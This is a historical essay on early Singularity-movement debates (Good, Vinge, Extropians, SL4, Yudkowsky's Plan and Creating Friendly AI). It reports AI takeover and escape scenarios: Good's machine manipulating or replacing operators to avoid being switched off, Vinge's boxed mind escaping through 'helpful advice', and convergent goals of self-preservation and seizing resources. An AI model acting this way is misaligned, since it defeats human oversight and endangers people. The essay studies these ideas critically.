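# Friendly or unfriendly AI first: the early Singularity movement's debate about the main risk to humanity

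## The Singularity and the people who argued about it, up to 1998

In the 1990s, a small movement of transhumanists used the word "Singularity" to mean the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence and the unpredictable change that would follow. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Members of the movement argued, mostly on electronic mailing lists, about what a smarter mind would do to everyone else. It might protect humanity from war and from weapons built atom by atom, or it might be badly designed and destroy humanity. Many of the writers believed both were possible, so much of the debate was about whether a helpful mind, a harmful mind, or some other disaster would come first.

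The movement took most of its starting ideas from two older authors: I. J. Good, a British statistician, and Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician who also wrote science fiction.

### Good's intelligence explosion

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Good expected the first one to contain a vast amount of artificial neural circuitry. Later writers kept returning to a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, which argues that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence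 would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

The argument includes no estimate of how much better each machine would be than the last, or of how long each redesign would take. It is equally consistent with an explosion lasting decades and one lasting an afternoon, and the movement later split over how long it would last.

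Good also wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The organism.earth version leaves out this condition, but *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of research on AI and human extinction, quotes it. Good's paper therefore treats the machine both as something humanity needs in order to survive and as something it might fail to control.

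*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the danger, quotes a 1959 paper in which Good already expected an intelligence explosion to end in either utopia or extermination, and thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 Good responded to the suggestion that people could simply switch off the power. Good answered that the machine could recommend its own operators and recommend paying them well. It could choose older men who did not fear losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed, then imprisoned. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's motivation, since they could not count on being able to switch it off. By 1982 Good was considering building the machine first and then asking it to solve the ethical problems that philosophers had failed to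 solve, which is safe only if people can already trust the machine's answers.

### Vinge's essay and the problem of confinement

Vinge first wrote about the Singularity in print in a short opinion piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The version that spread was a talk for a NASA symposium ten years later. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used the word for the point at which people must discard their existing models of the world. He noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken in the 1950s of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity and thought that without it there would be only a glut of technical riches.

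Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three depended on better hardware, and based on the steady trend in hardware, Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

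The case for a sharp break rests on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A mind that could run such experiments even faster would be about as far ahead of humans as humans are of other animals. Vinge expected the trigger to surprise even the researchers involved, and imagined them saying afterwards that they had only been "tweaking some parameters".

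Vinge thought that if the Singularity was possible at all, no one could prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the work only ensures that someone else gets there first. This argument about rivalry between people recurs in nearly every later debate over a ban.

Vinge then turned to a proposal for controlling superhuman machines. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* made molecular nanotechnology famous, had suggested confining them with physical barriers or rules so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge answered with a thought experiment about a person locked in a house, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of the prisoner's own time, each lasting about half a minute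 for the masters, the prisoner would surely find "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. This prisoner illustrated only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running fast. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind, as a human mind differs from a dog's, and a dog's mind running for a thousand years might never reach a human insight.

The thought experiment is persuasive but not a proof. It assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, which is natural for a human but has to be argued for in a machine. It also assumes that the masters act on the prisoner's advice. If they never did, they would be safer but would have no reason to build the machine.

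Vinge had a different objection to rules built into the machine's mind, like the laws Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous model. On this view, someone might know how to build a safe machine and still lose to a rival who did not bother.

Vinge thought the physical extinction of the human race was one possible result of the Singularity, and perhaps not the worst. Superhuman minds might keep human-equivalent ones as components of their devices, and treat them somewhat as people treat animals. Vinge had hoped that "intelligence amplification", the improvement of people through networks and interfaces, would be safer, but was left unsure. An early reader had objected that it would create a sinister elite. Vinge also conceded that, because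 humans have an evolved habit of deadly competition, a creature designed from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human.

The essay offers little hope of stopping or containing the Singularity, but it notes that people would start the process and had "the freedom to establish initial conditions". The movement pursued that possibility. Its members also had an argument for hurrying, from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. In the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Moravec grants that intelligent machines threaten human existence but recommends them anyway, arguing that a lethal virus or an asteroid will come sooner or later and only a more capable culture can survive it.

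### The Extropians list

The people who turned these ideas into a running debate met through a magazine called *Extropy*, a word coined as the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. According to Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed*, the first issue came out in the late summer of 1988, with 50 copies printed. The philosopher Max More edited the magazine with a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow, and it covered life extension, machine intelligence, space travel and copying minds into computers. An e-mail list followed in 1991 and a conference in 1994.

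Several people who matter to the later debate wrote on the Extropians list. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a searchable copy of the archive, names Drexler, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the cryptographer Hal Finney and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others. Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, was still a teenager when the 1990s debate took shape. Eugen Leitl, a chemist by training, was another frequent poster.

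James Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, describes the Extropians' journal as committed to radical libertarianism, with essays on law produced by private firms and on order that arises without anyone in charge. He says the list attracted mostly young, well-educated American men, most of whom shared this outlook and had never met another Extropian in person. Goertzel reports More's complaint that governments were slowing research in crucial areas. The Observer (1995), in a teasing cover story, reported that Extropians were equally confident in technology and didn't worry about the hole in the ozone layer because they thought somebody would fix it. People who thought this way were little inclined to let a regulator control AI, and their first response to a dangerous technology was to look for a better one.

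Not everyone accepted Vinge's picture. Finney and Hanson were among those who argued over it in September 1998. According to one post in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, people might be like ants compared with the minds that came later, but could still expect to predict some of what those minds would do.

### SL4 and the Institute

By the spring of 1999, some members of the Extropians list wanted less talk. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a separate list for Singularitarians, people who think the Singularity is desirable and work to bring it about. He called the Extropians list its parent and repeated three complaints about it: too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do anything, and too many poor posts. The new list was meant to help its members reach the Singularity "as fast as possible". Its rules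 excluded general debate on ethics and on whether a given future was desirable, and they relaxed the entry standards for any millionaire who showed an interest. The charter's description of the list's purpose does not mention safety.

SL4 was a later list with a wider brief. It was running by March 2000, when Greg A (2000), in *Re: washington post article*, answered a message sent to it on the 12th about a computer scientist's warning that new technologies might bring something like human extinction. The name comes from Yudkowsky's scale of "future shock" levels, which runs from zero, the technology of ordinary life, to four, the Singularity. The Foresight Institute, in *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, told readers they could find their own level because lower ones seem boring and higher ones look flaky. In October 2000 Yudkowsky complained, in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist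 Moms and Dads?*, that people were using the scale for whatever fascinated them, when it was supposed to measure what no longer shocked them. The list was therefore for people who could discuss superhuman minds calmly and without introductory explanations. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a moderated "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" one. It still had ties to the Extropy Institute, which lent its server for SL4's first live chat.

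Also in 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (the Institute). According to Burden et al., it first aimed to build a safe advanced AI itself. It later turned to warning about the dangers, and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### The vocabulary

These lists produced many terms. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky 2001), the Institute's first long treatment of the subject, is more than forty pages long. Readers need only a few of the terms to follow the debate.

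A seed AI starts below human level and repeatedly redesigns itself to become more intelligent. This is Good's intelligence explosion with a lower starting point, because the first machine only has to be able to improve its own design. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, used the term more broadly to cover general intelligence, self-improvement and friendliness, and guessed that these would take 80, 10 and 10 per cent of the effort respectively.

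A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability that is too fast for people to react to, while a soft takeoff is gradual. By October 2000, Yudkowsky and Goertzel openly disagreed about which was more likely. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky (2000) reported that Goertzel, who was then building an AI at the company Webmind, expected a friendly machine to grow slowly more intelligent inside a human economy. Yudkowsky thought a very rapid rise more likely. He hoped that even if Goertzel still disagreed, he would at least design for the fast case, as engineers build bridges stronger than they expect to need.

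A Friendly AI, often written with a capital F, reliably benefits people and does not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. Friendliness differs from Good's requirement of docility. When a poster argued that any useful AI must be uncontrollable, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: DiscoveryCh - AI*, replied that Gandhi and Martin Luther King were altruistic but neither docile nor controllable. Friendliness also differs slightly from alignment, the term used now. Burden et al. call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, institution or group, so an AI could be aligned with a tyrant and still be a disaster for everyone else.

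An unfriendly AI is a powerful one whose goals lead it to harm people, usually because of bad design rather than malice. At a meeting in 2000, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that a machine told to settle the Goldbach conjecture, an old problem about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity to stop anyone interfering with the work. Yudkowsky retold the example with some impatience. Writers today more often call such a system misaligned or rogue.

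### What survives of the record

The Extropians list was private in its first years. Subscribers paid, and nobody could share a message without its author's permission. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, explained that a public archive would require permission from a great many people, and judged everything of value from that period "essentially lost". After another member told him that nobody had archived the early days, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, replied that he had practically all the messages since 1991 or 1992, and believed that at least two other people did too. So the early messages still existed in 1999 but were unpublished. A few fragments are available elsewhere, such as the list statistics that Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, forwarded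 to a cryptography list.

The public archive of the Extropians mailing list was working by July 1996. Its surviving copy holds about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 people, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. A reader commented there that about a year and a half separates the end of that copy from the start of the successor list's archive. SL4's messages also survive in a mirror. Most of what the Extropians said to one another about AI before 1996 is unavailable, so nobody can say with confidence which of them first proposed a given idea.

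## 1996 to 2000: nanotechnology as the deadline and AI as the way out

At first, Singularitarians expected molecular nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom, to destroy humanity, and they hoped AI would prevent that. Between 1998 and 2000 Yudkowsky turned this view into a plan with target dates, and other members of the Extropians list disputed most of its steps.

In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled starting out, as a child, on the side of technological progress. At nine, he read a book by Jerry Pournelle that answered the predictions of famine and exhausted resources common in the 1960s and 1970s. His father used to say that the present system would have outlawed the car to protect the saddle industry. In *Nanotechnology* (November 1996), Yudkowsky wrote to someone who had praised the technology in *Fortune* magazine. He described nanotechnology as a materialist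 utopia and complained only that his correspondent seemed not to know about the far more powerful technologies for enhancing intelligence.

By December 1998 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to be fatal. Billy Brown, another poster on the list, quoted Yudkowsky's reason for hurrying towards AI: "Primarily to beat the nanotechnologists." Yudkowsky wrote that if nuclear war did not kill everyone around 2000, grey goo would a few years later. He saw no point in trying to slow nanotechnology down, since that would only put it in the hands of Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex, an American company set up to develop it.

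### From grey goo to nanowar

Drexler's version of nanotechnology depends on the assembler, a tiny machine that can position single molecules and build copies of itself. Grey goo is what would result if assemblers escaped by accident and turned the living world into more assemblers. Nanowar is war fought with weapons made using nanotechnology. Some people hoped for "active shields", defensive nanomachines that would hunt down hostile ones.

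Yudkowsky (1999), in *Major Technologies*, expected the first uses of nanotechnology to be entirely destructive. He thought researchers at Zyvex, or at the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, would naively publish their results, and someone would reduce the Earth to grey goo. The threat of nanotechnology might also provoke a nuclear war. His best hope was a seed AI, and he expected the outcome, good or bad, to be decided by 2025, with 2005 and 2040 as the limits. He suggested that Zyvex's researchers work in threes, because pairs were not safe enough, that everyone take the best truth tests available, and that the equipment ideally be kept on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon.

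Yudkowsky argued that the threat of retaliation, which had restrained both sides during the Cold War, would not deter the use of nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would be far more destructive than nuclear weapons, require less visible preparation, favour whoever struck first, and bring greater gains to its user. A nuclear power that felt threatened might therefore attack before its rival was ready. He granted that active shields might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but thought military goo would win every time. A few days later he recalled an earlier debate in which he had pointed out that nobody had proposed a shield able to withstand nuclear weapons, and someone had answered, "That's not fair."

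In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, Yudkowsky (August 1999) gave rough times for what would follow the first working nanotechnology. He expected military attack goo after three months, spaceships after six, shields against accidental goo after a year, and a working lunar colony after two years. He thought there would never be shields against military goo. On these guesses, attack goo would exist nine months before even the weaker kind of shield, and 21 months before there was a colony to flee to. He expected the United States government to confiscate the technology, and thought the likely results were a dictatorship or a nanowar.

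Yudkowsky then dropped the accident from his argument. In November 1999 he wrote that he was worried about nanowar rather than grey goo, since any half-sane designer could build systems that were not vulnerable to grey goo. He had been reading about the two world wars and concluded that "real wars" are fought with every possible tool. The history is less clear than that, since the main powers in Europe kept large stocks of poison gas throughout the Second World War but largely held them back from the battlefield.

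### Brown's case for small steps

Brown never found grey goo plausible. In December 1998 he argued that design would be the bottleneck. Even a fairly specialised assembler would have more components than a space shuttle, and some of the more ambitious proposals would have more distinct parts than all of present civilisation. Until someone solved this problem, he expected progress to come in "baby steps", with no group far ahead of the others. He also distrusted any single being with unlimited power, and preferred a Singularity brought about by a large community of near-equals who could restrain one another.

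The next month, Yudkowsky raised the prospect of nuclear war. Brown replied that the weapons that existed then could set industry back to its pre-Second World War level for a couple of decades, but could not end civilisation. He said that the death toll would be huge but that there would still be a Singularity. Yudkowsky doubted that the survivors would do better at the second attempt. He guessed that the resources needed for nanotechnology would recover quickly, and that a frightened public would turn against intelligence enhancement more than against the weapons.

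They also disagreed about which kind of nanotechnology was worse. Brown had described a doomsday scenario in which automated engineering came well before nanotechnology, so designs would be ready as soon as anyone could build them. If the two developed together, he expected a hard takeoff to the Singularity. Yudkowsky expected the reverse. He thought that a group that gained overwhelming nanotechnology at once could take over the world with little trouble, and even evacuate the planet in an emergency. Primitive nanotechnology would lead to unstable competition and wars with "half-baked weapons", and he thought nanotechnology would start out primitive.

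By July 2000 Yudkowsky had moved closer to Brown's view of how fast nanotechnology would develop. He suggested that teams of engineers might have to assemble complicated objects slowly and carefully, watching for errors. He thought the first materials might cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram, with prices falling tenfold each year or so. He still expected the balance of power to break down, because a country that could manufacture raw diamond automatically would have better fighter jets, and soon afterwards could separate isotopes and mass-produce nuclear weapons.

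Brown's argument therefore ruled out a sudden catastrophe but not an arms race, though it weakened the case for an arms race ending in war, since slow and expensive progress gives rivals time to notice one another and respond. Deciding between the two men would have required an account of what nanotechnology could do at each stage and how long each stage would last. Yudkowsky (2000) admitted in *The Plan to Singularity* that he could not find such an account.

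### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky had announced the Plan, a document of about 400 kilobytes, on New Year's Day. It covered technology, publicity, fundraising and what to do if everything went wrong. In *SITE*, Yudkowsky (2000) gave its target date as 2010, "Assuming we get started soon".

In the Plan, Yudkowsky defined success as a world in which at least one transhuman was powerful enough to head off disaster and "take the next step into the future". This definition did not require the transhuman to be kind. Failure was any event that sterilised the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System, though he thought billions of deaths would probably count as a partial failure. He considered AI the best candidate for success and nanotechnology the most likely cause of failure, so AI had to come first.

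A powerful AI could prevent a nanowar by getting nanotechnology before anyone else. In *The next 100 months*, an imagined timetable from late 1999, a seed AI starts running on 8 January 2008. It begins to redesign itself at nine in the morning, and by ten it controls a small nanotechnology laboratory in the Institute's basement.

Yudkowsky planned to develop a seed AI through commercial software. He thought a mind was too complex for any one project to write with realistic funding, so he wanted volunteers to develop the core as open-source software. The first product would be an assistant for programmers that found bugs and made software cheaper to write. Companies would adopt it to save money, and the industry that grew up around it would contribute improvements to the core. He was encouraged by Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had shown promise in tasks from game-playing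 to circuit design. He guessed that $100,000 would be enough to start the project and $300,000 would keep it going for three years. He also wanted supporters to fight any regulation of AI, and to evade it if it passed.

Much of this was soon out of date. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the Institute's founding to 27 July 2000 and the notice marking large parts of the Plan as obsolete to 1 September. Yudkowsky now believed that a small private team might build a seed AI with fewer resources, and he no longer planned open-source development. The industry became a fallback, but the race with nanotechnology remained.

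### Dates at the current rate

To work out how fast the project had to go, Yudkowsky used dates in "CRNS time", short for "Current Rate No Singularity". These were his best guesses of when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace, nobody intervened and none of the other technologies on the list arrived first.

| Technology | CRNS date | Years after nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
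| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010 | 0 |
| Adults re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 | 5 |
| AI | 2020 | 10 |
| Headbands linking brain and computer | 2020 | 10 |
| People modified as children to think better | 2030 | 20 |
| Uploading, the copying of a mind into a computer | 2040 | 30 |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 | 50 |

The date for nanotechnology was the middle of a wide range. Drexler gave 2015 in a 1995 magazine article. Yudkowsky first put the midpoint at 2012, with a 95 per cent chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020, then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier after news of breakthroughs and large investments.

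A poster called den Otter, who wanted humans to upload themselves before anyone built an AI, asked how nanotechnology could arrive in 2015 and uploading only in 2040, when assemblers ought to make uploading much easier. Yudkowsky replied that each date ignored the other technologies, so 2040 was the date for uploading without nanotechnology. He expected uploading about four years after nanotechnology arrived, but the weapons would exist for most of that time.

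At the current rate, AI would arrive ten years after nanotechnology, and uploading thirty years after. Yudkowsky considered AI relatively easy to invest in and accelerate, so making up ten years looked possible. Uploading was much harder to speed up, and he thought it basically could not arrive first. He therefore set a target of 2005 to 2010 for the seed AI, as a deadline rather than a forecast. He wrote that nobody could count on finishing by 2005 or on delaying nanotechnology until 2020. He estimated that an AI finished in 2010 would have about an even chance of arriving before nanotechnology.

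### If nanotechnology came first

Because the margin was so thin, Yudkowsky also planned for losing the race. His first priority was to keep some part of humanity alive, most likely in a survival station in space. The station would have to support life indefinitely, let its population grow into a culture of reasonable size, be ready before military nanotechnology and lie outside the line of fire. He proposed designing it in advance to shorten the gap between the invention of nanotechnology and the launch. He reasoned that someone would eventually write an AI as long as intelligence survived somewhere in the Solar System.

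Yudkowsky thought the most effective preparation was to design a "brute-force" seed AI beforehand and leave it switched off until nanotechnology produced vastly faster computers. The chess computer Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov by examining, by his figures, two billion moves a second against Kasparov's two, and he thought a crude seed AI might also make up for its stupidity with speed. In March 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) told someone working to prevent a nanowar that the task was hopeless in the long run, but that a delay of a couple of years after the first nanocomputers would help. He asked for at least 10^17 operations a second, and thought brute force would probably need 10^21. He said the machines should go to the AI researchers Douglas Hofstadter and Lenat, to Moravec and to himself.

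Yudkowsky also considered more desperate fallbacks. One was to attach nanodevices to a volunteer's neurons, in the hope of producing someone clever enough to write the AI or rescue humanity some other way. He noted that nanodevices that could work safely inside a body would probably arrive after nanotech weapons. He also suggested storing knowledge of AI and computing where it might survive, perhaps in Australia, in case the prospect of nanotechnology set off a nuclear war, so that AI would have a better chance the next time.

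### Why almost any Singularity would do

In March 1999 Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". His most realistic dates were a nanowar before 2015 and a seed AI in 2020. His earliest date for a nanowar was 2003, and the most optimistic date for his own AI project was 2006. The war came first in both cases, so by these estimates survival depended on the AI arriving early, the war starting late, or both. Neither a nanowar nor a seed AI of the kind he meant arrived by those dates.

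Lyle Burkhead, who considered himself an outsider, told the list that it was as out of touch with reality as the Scientologists. Yudkowsky answered that there was obviously a 1 per cent chance of the Earth being destroyed, and asked, "So why not a 10% chance, or a 70% chance, or a 95% chance?" This is a good reply to anyone who thinks destruction is impossible, but it gives no reason to choose 70 per cent over 10.

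Den Otter objected to the forecast's conclusion because he thought Yudkowsky overestimated weapons, "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and underestimated the Powers, the list's word for vastly superhuman minds. Den Otter wanted to escape to Mars and delay the Singularity at almost any cost until he could become a Power himself. Yudkowsky replied that if only one person could ever become a Power, each person's chance was one in six billion, and everyone would have reason to sabotage everyone else. He would rather take his chances with a Power, which might be benevolent, than with goo, which could not decide to spare anyone. He concluded that people would do best to build an AI "as fast as possible", almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile.

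On this reasoning, hurrying is right if an AI built in a hurry is more likely to treat people well than humanity is to survive without one. In a passage that Brown quoted, Yudkowsky called the treatment people would get from the Powers "a fifty-fifty coinflip", but thought this chance about ten times larger than that of all other good outcomes combined. If humanity's chance without such an AI is that small, even a rather dangerous AI is worth building. Brown thought humanity's chance was much higher, because he expected a gradual development that people could cope with. He still favoured speed, because he thought a harmful AI unlikely and wanted practical immortality to arrive before more people died.

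The same comparison explains why Yudkowsky opposed fights between supporters of different Singularities. Someone might reasonably believe that uploaded humans would be nicer than AIs, but sabotaging AI research for that reason would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely. "I don't think we can afford to be picky," he wrote. He would not sabotage nanotechnology either. He told den Otter that he could stop only the people he could influence, who were probably the best ones to have the technology, and that attacks on them would invite attacks on AI researchers. He thought that AI and nanotechnology were equally destructive as weapons, but that an AI "can have a conscience".

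### A worked decision

In the Plan, Yudkowsky compared actions by multiplying the probability of each possible future by its value and adding up the results. In his example, action 1 has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanowar and a 50 per cent chance of leading to the Singularity. With action 2, both chances are lower, at 20 and 45 per cent respectively.

He did not fill in the values. Suppose that nanowar is worth 0, the Singularity 1, and every other outcome *v*. Those other outcomes have a probability of 20 per cent under action 1 and 35 per cent under action 2, so the totals are:

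- action 1: 0.50 + 0.20*v*
- action 2: 0.45 + 0.35*v*

The recommendation depends on *v*, a guess at the value of a world that has had neither nanowar nor a Singularity yet. Action 2 scores higher only if *v* is greater than one third. If *v* is 0.5, action 2 scores 0.625 and action 1 scores 0.60. If *v* is 0.3, action 1 scores 0.56 and action 2 scores 0.555. Giving such a world the 30 per cent chance in the 1999 forecast puts *v* at about 0.3.

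It also depends on counting every Singularity as a success. If the Singularity is equally likely to end well or in extermination, its value falls to 0.5 and the threshold for *v* falls to one sixth. With *v* still at 0.3, the safer action scores higher, at 0.33 against 0.31. Doubt about the AI is therefore a reason to wait, unless waiting has almost no value.

Yudkowsky wrote that he had never used such arithmetic, and that estimating the quantities to within an order of magnitude was enough to produce clear advice. He thought the method was wrong for any decision where small changes in the model changed the advice. By that rule, his own example gives no usable answer. His argument for hurrying meets that standard only if the chance of surviving without AI was very small, an estimate Brown disputed.

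### Leaving morality to the machine

Another reason Yudkowsky was not picky was that he believed a superintelligence would find out what was right, and that people should not try to settle the question for it. In January 1999 he wrote that he had no idea what the objective morality was, and that if he had known, he would not have been building superintelligences to tell him.

Yudkowsky had defended this view against Bostrom the month before. Bostrom thought people already knew some moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. He argued that waiting a year would be right if it greatly improved everyone's chance of surviving the Singularity. Yudkowsky answered that if human survival was the moral thing, the superintelligences would be bound by the same reasoning. If they were not bound by morality, he said, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to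 find out except by trying. He did not care morally whether the Singularity came now or centuries later. He was in a hurry because humanity might wipe itself out first, and he thought delay far more likely to make things worse.

His later forecast allows a rough check on that claim. If it means a 70 per cent risk of destruction by 2015, spread equally over the sixteen years from 1999, that is about 7 per cent a year. If an AI built at once has a 50 per cent chance of treating people well, a year's delay is worthwhile when it raises that chance above about 54 per cent. So even on a very pessimistic view of nanotechnology, Bostrom's year of delay could be worthwhile, provided that people know how to use it.

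Bostrom also doubted that intelligence guaranteed good behaviour. A superintelligence might recognise what was good and have no desire to do it, so he thought its builders should give it strong moral drives that placed great value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked Bostrom to define "human", and imagined a machine that followed an overly rigid definition and kept people alive for ever, forbidding them to upload or even relieve their boredom. He said small errors in the first version might cancel out, or might grow as the AI redesigned itself. He thought builders should program it to look for correct answers rather than a particular set of answers, and that making sure it was kind to humans would be immoral.

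Bostrom (1998) accepted that a mistake in an AI's values could be fatal, but thought safeguards could reduce the risk, such as a clause that let humans or their descendants democratically overrule its other laws. He argued that people should put a premium on human survival because they wanted to survive, even if doing so was slightly immoral. He added that this was sensible insurance from Yudkowsky's point of view too, since human life might turn out to have great moral value. Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a giant truck that nobody could stop, and Bostrom wanted to start steering it as early as possible.

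Yudkowsky's warning about rigid definitions was serious, but his alternative had the same difficulty, because someone would have to define "correct answers" before programming a machine to seek them. When a poster asked for a non-circular definition of objective morality, Yudkowsky suggested "the set of choices made by an SI" (a superintelligence), which would make the machine's choices right whatever it did to people.

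He later rejected the whole approach. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he called it an embarrassing error and said that he had taken "a mysterious view of morality". *Could Anything Be Right?*, from the same year, explains that he had assumed a generic superintelligence was bound to find the right answer, and that he had avoided thinking about where it would get a procedure for finding that answer if he could not write one into the first AI.

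## 2000 to 2001: how an AI was to be made friendly, and how it could go wrong

In 1998 Yudkowsky told Bostrom that giving an AI a built-in concern for human survival was exactly the wrong answer. Less than two years later he set aside his main paper on building an AI to write what he expected to be a short one on keeping it friendly. Yudkowsky (2001) released a draft for comment that April in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*. The draft had taken him eight months and was about twice as long as the rest of the main paper.

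The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), followed on 15 June. In it, Yudkowsky asked what could keep an AI kind to people once it could rewrite itself and was far cleverer than its makers. He ruled out any method that depended on the AI staying limited or believing something false, because such methods would fail in the long run. He also planned for bad conditions, as he had urged Goertzel to do. He assumed that the AI would go from takeoff to superintelligence in weeks or hours, have its own nanotechnology and be able to hide its thoughts, and that its programmers would have made basic philosophical mistakes.

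He justified this by the stakes. A badly designed traffic controller might endanger a few million people, and a superintelligence would endanger billions. By strict calculation, a 0.1 per cent chance of creating the superintelligence would deserve as much preparation as a 100 per cent chance of creating the traffic controller. He did not follow this calculation strictly, but he thought preparations should reflect the stakes as well as the probabilities.

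### Why an AI would not be selfish

In much of the book, Yudkowsky argued against imagining that an AI would think like a human. He asked what would happen if someone punched an AI in the nose. A human's fists clench and adrenaline flows, because retaliation protected our ancestors from further attacks. Evolution built this complex reaction over a very long time, and it does not appear in source code by accident. A young AI might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. To reinvent retaliation, it would have to work out that the human meant to hit it, that the target was the AI as a whole and not its memory chips, and that hitting back would change how people behaved later.

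People who argued with Yudkowsky usually replied that retaliation is sometimes useful, so a self-improving AI would give itself an instinct to retaliate in order to save time. Yudkowsky answered that a brain needs ready-made reactions because neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, whereas a processor running at two billion ticks a second can work out the reasons for hitting back each time. In his view, an instinct would make the AI perhaps 1 per cent faster, but would also make it retaliate when restraint would serve its goals better. Since the AI would judge the change by its present goals, it would reject the instinct.

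He gave the same explanation for selfishness. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so people's goals centre on themselves. A builder would have to add a self-centred goal system to an AI. An unselfish AI would therefore have no suppressed selfishness that might one day break out.

Yudkowsky explained the human lust for power by imagining four equally able people who want to be chief of a tribe. The first admits he wants the perks. The second honestly promises to do as well as anybody else. The third promises to do far better than the rest, and sincerely but wrongly believes it. The fourth makes the same promise but is lying. The third wins, because he makes the best promise and there is no lie to detect. Evolution therefore favoured people who seek power while honestly believing they seek it for everyone's good. An AI with no such ancestors would have no reason to overrate itself,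 and Yudkowsky considered the resentful, rebellious AIs of films absurd.

His argument rules out one motive for seizing power but not others. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that some subgoals are "convergent", meaning they help with many different final goals. Examples are staying in existence, becoming more capable, and turning all the matter in the solar system, including human bodies, into computing hardware. An AI whose goals left people out would have no reason not to do the last of these, even if it helped only slightly.

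The argument also applies best to an AI that programmers write by hand. Yudkowsky noted that a fairly stupid AI might pick up the idea of punching back from human literature, and might just as easily burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it any more. He made this point in a footnote, but it matters more now that AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

### Against laws and the adversarial attitude

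Yudkowsky used the term "adversarial attitude" for treating an AI as a resentful servant that rules must restrain. If the AI has no hidden resentment, such rules address the wrong problem. He compared this attitude to stories about wishes that go wrong, which he divided into two kinds. In one, a devil twists the words of a wish because it has wishes of its own. In the other, a golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, obeys the words because it cannot tell which results its master would accept. Adding clauses to the wish fixes neither problem. People who decide to cross a street don't worry that they will misread their own decision and pave the street over. Yudkowsky wanted an AI whose intentions arose the way a good person's do, so that nobody would have to translate them into orders.

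He also had a technical objection to laws like Asimov's. A seed AI can change any part of itself, so a feature lasts only if the AI sees a use for it. It would replace its fastest sorting routine if someone deleted it, because it wants to sort quickly, but it would sooner or later remove a prohibition that served none of its goals, treating it as dead code. The programmers would then need a second rule to protect the first and a third to protect the second, and would come to fear every increase in the AI's intelligence. He thought that writing a craving for ice cream into the code would work no better than typing at the console that the AI ought to have one.

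Yudkowsky wanted safeguards, but with the AI's consent. He argued that a Friendly AI would recommend precautions if asked about another new and untested AI, and that it should recommend them for itself too because it had no vanity. He called this agreement "unity of will".

### One goal at the top

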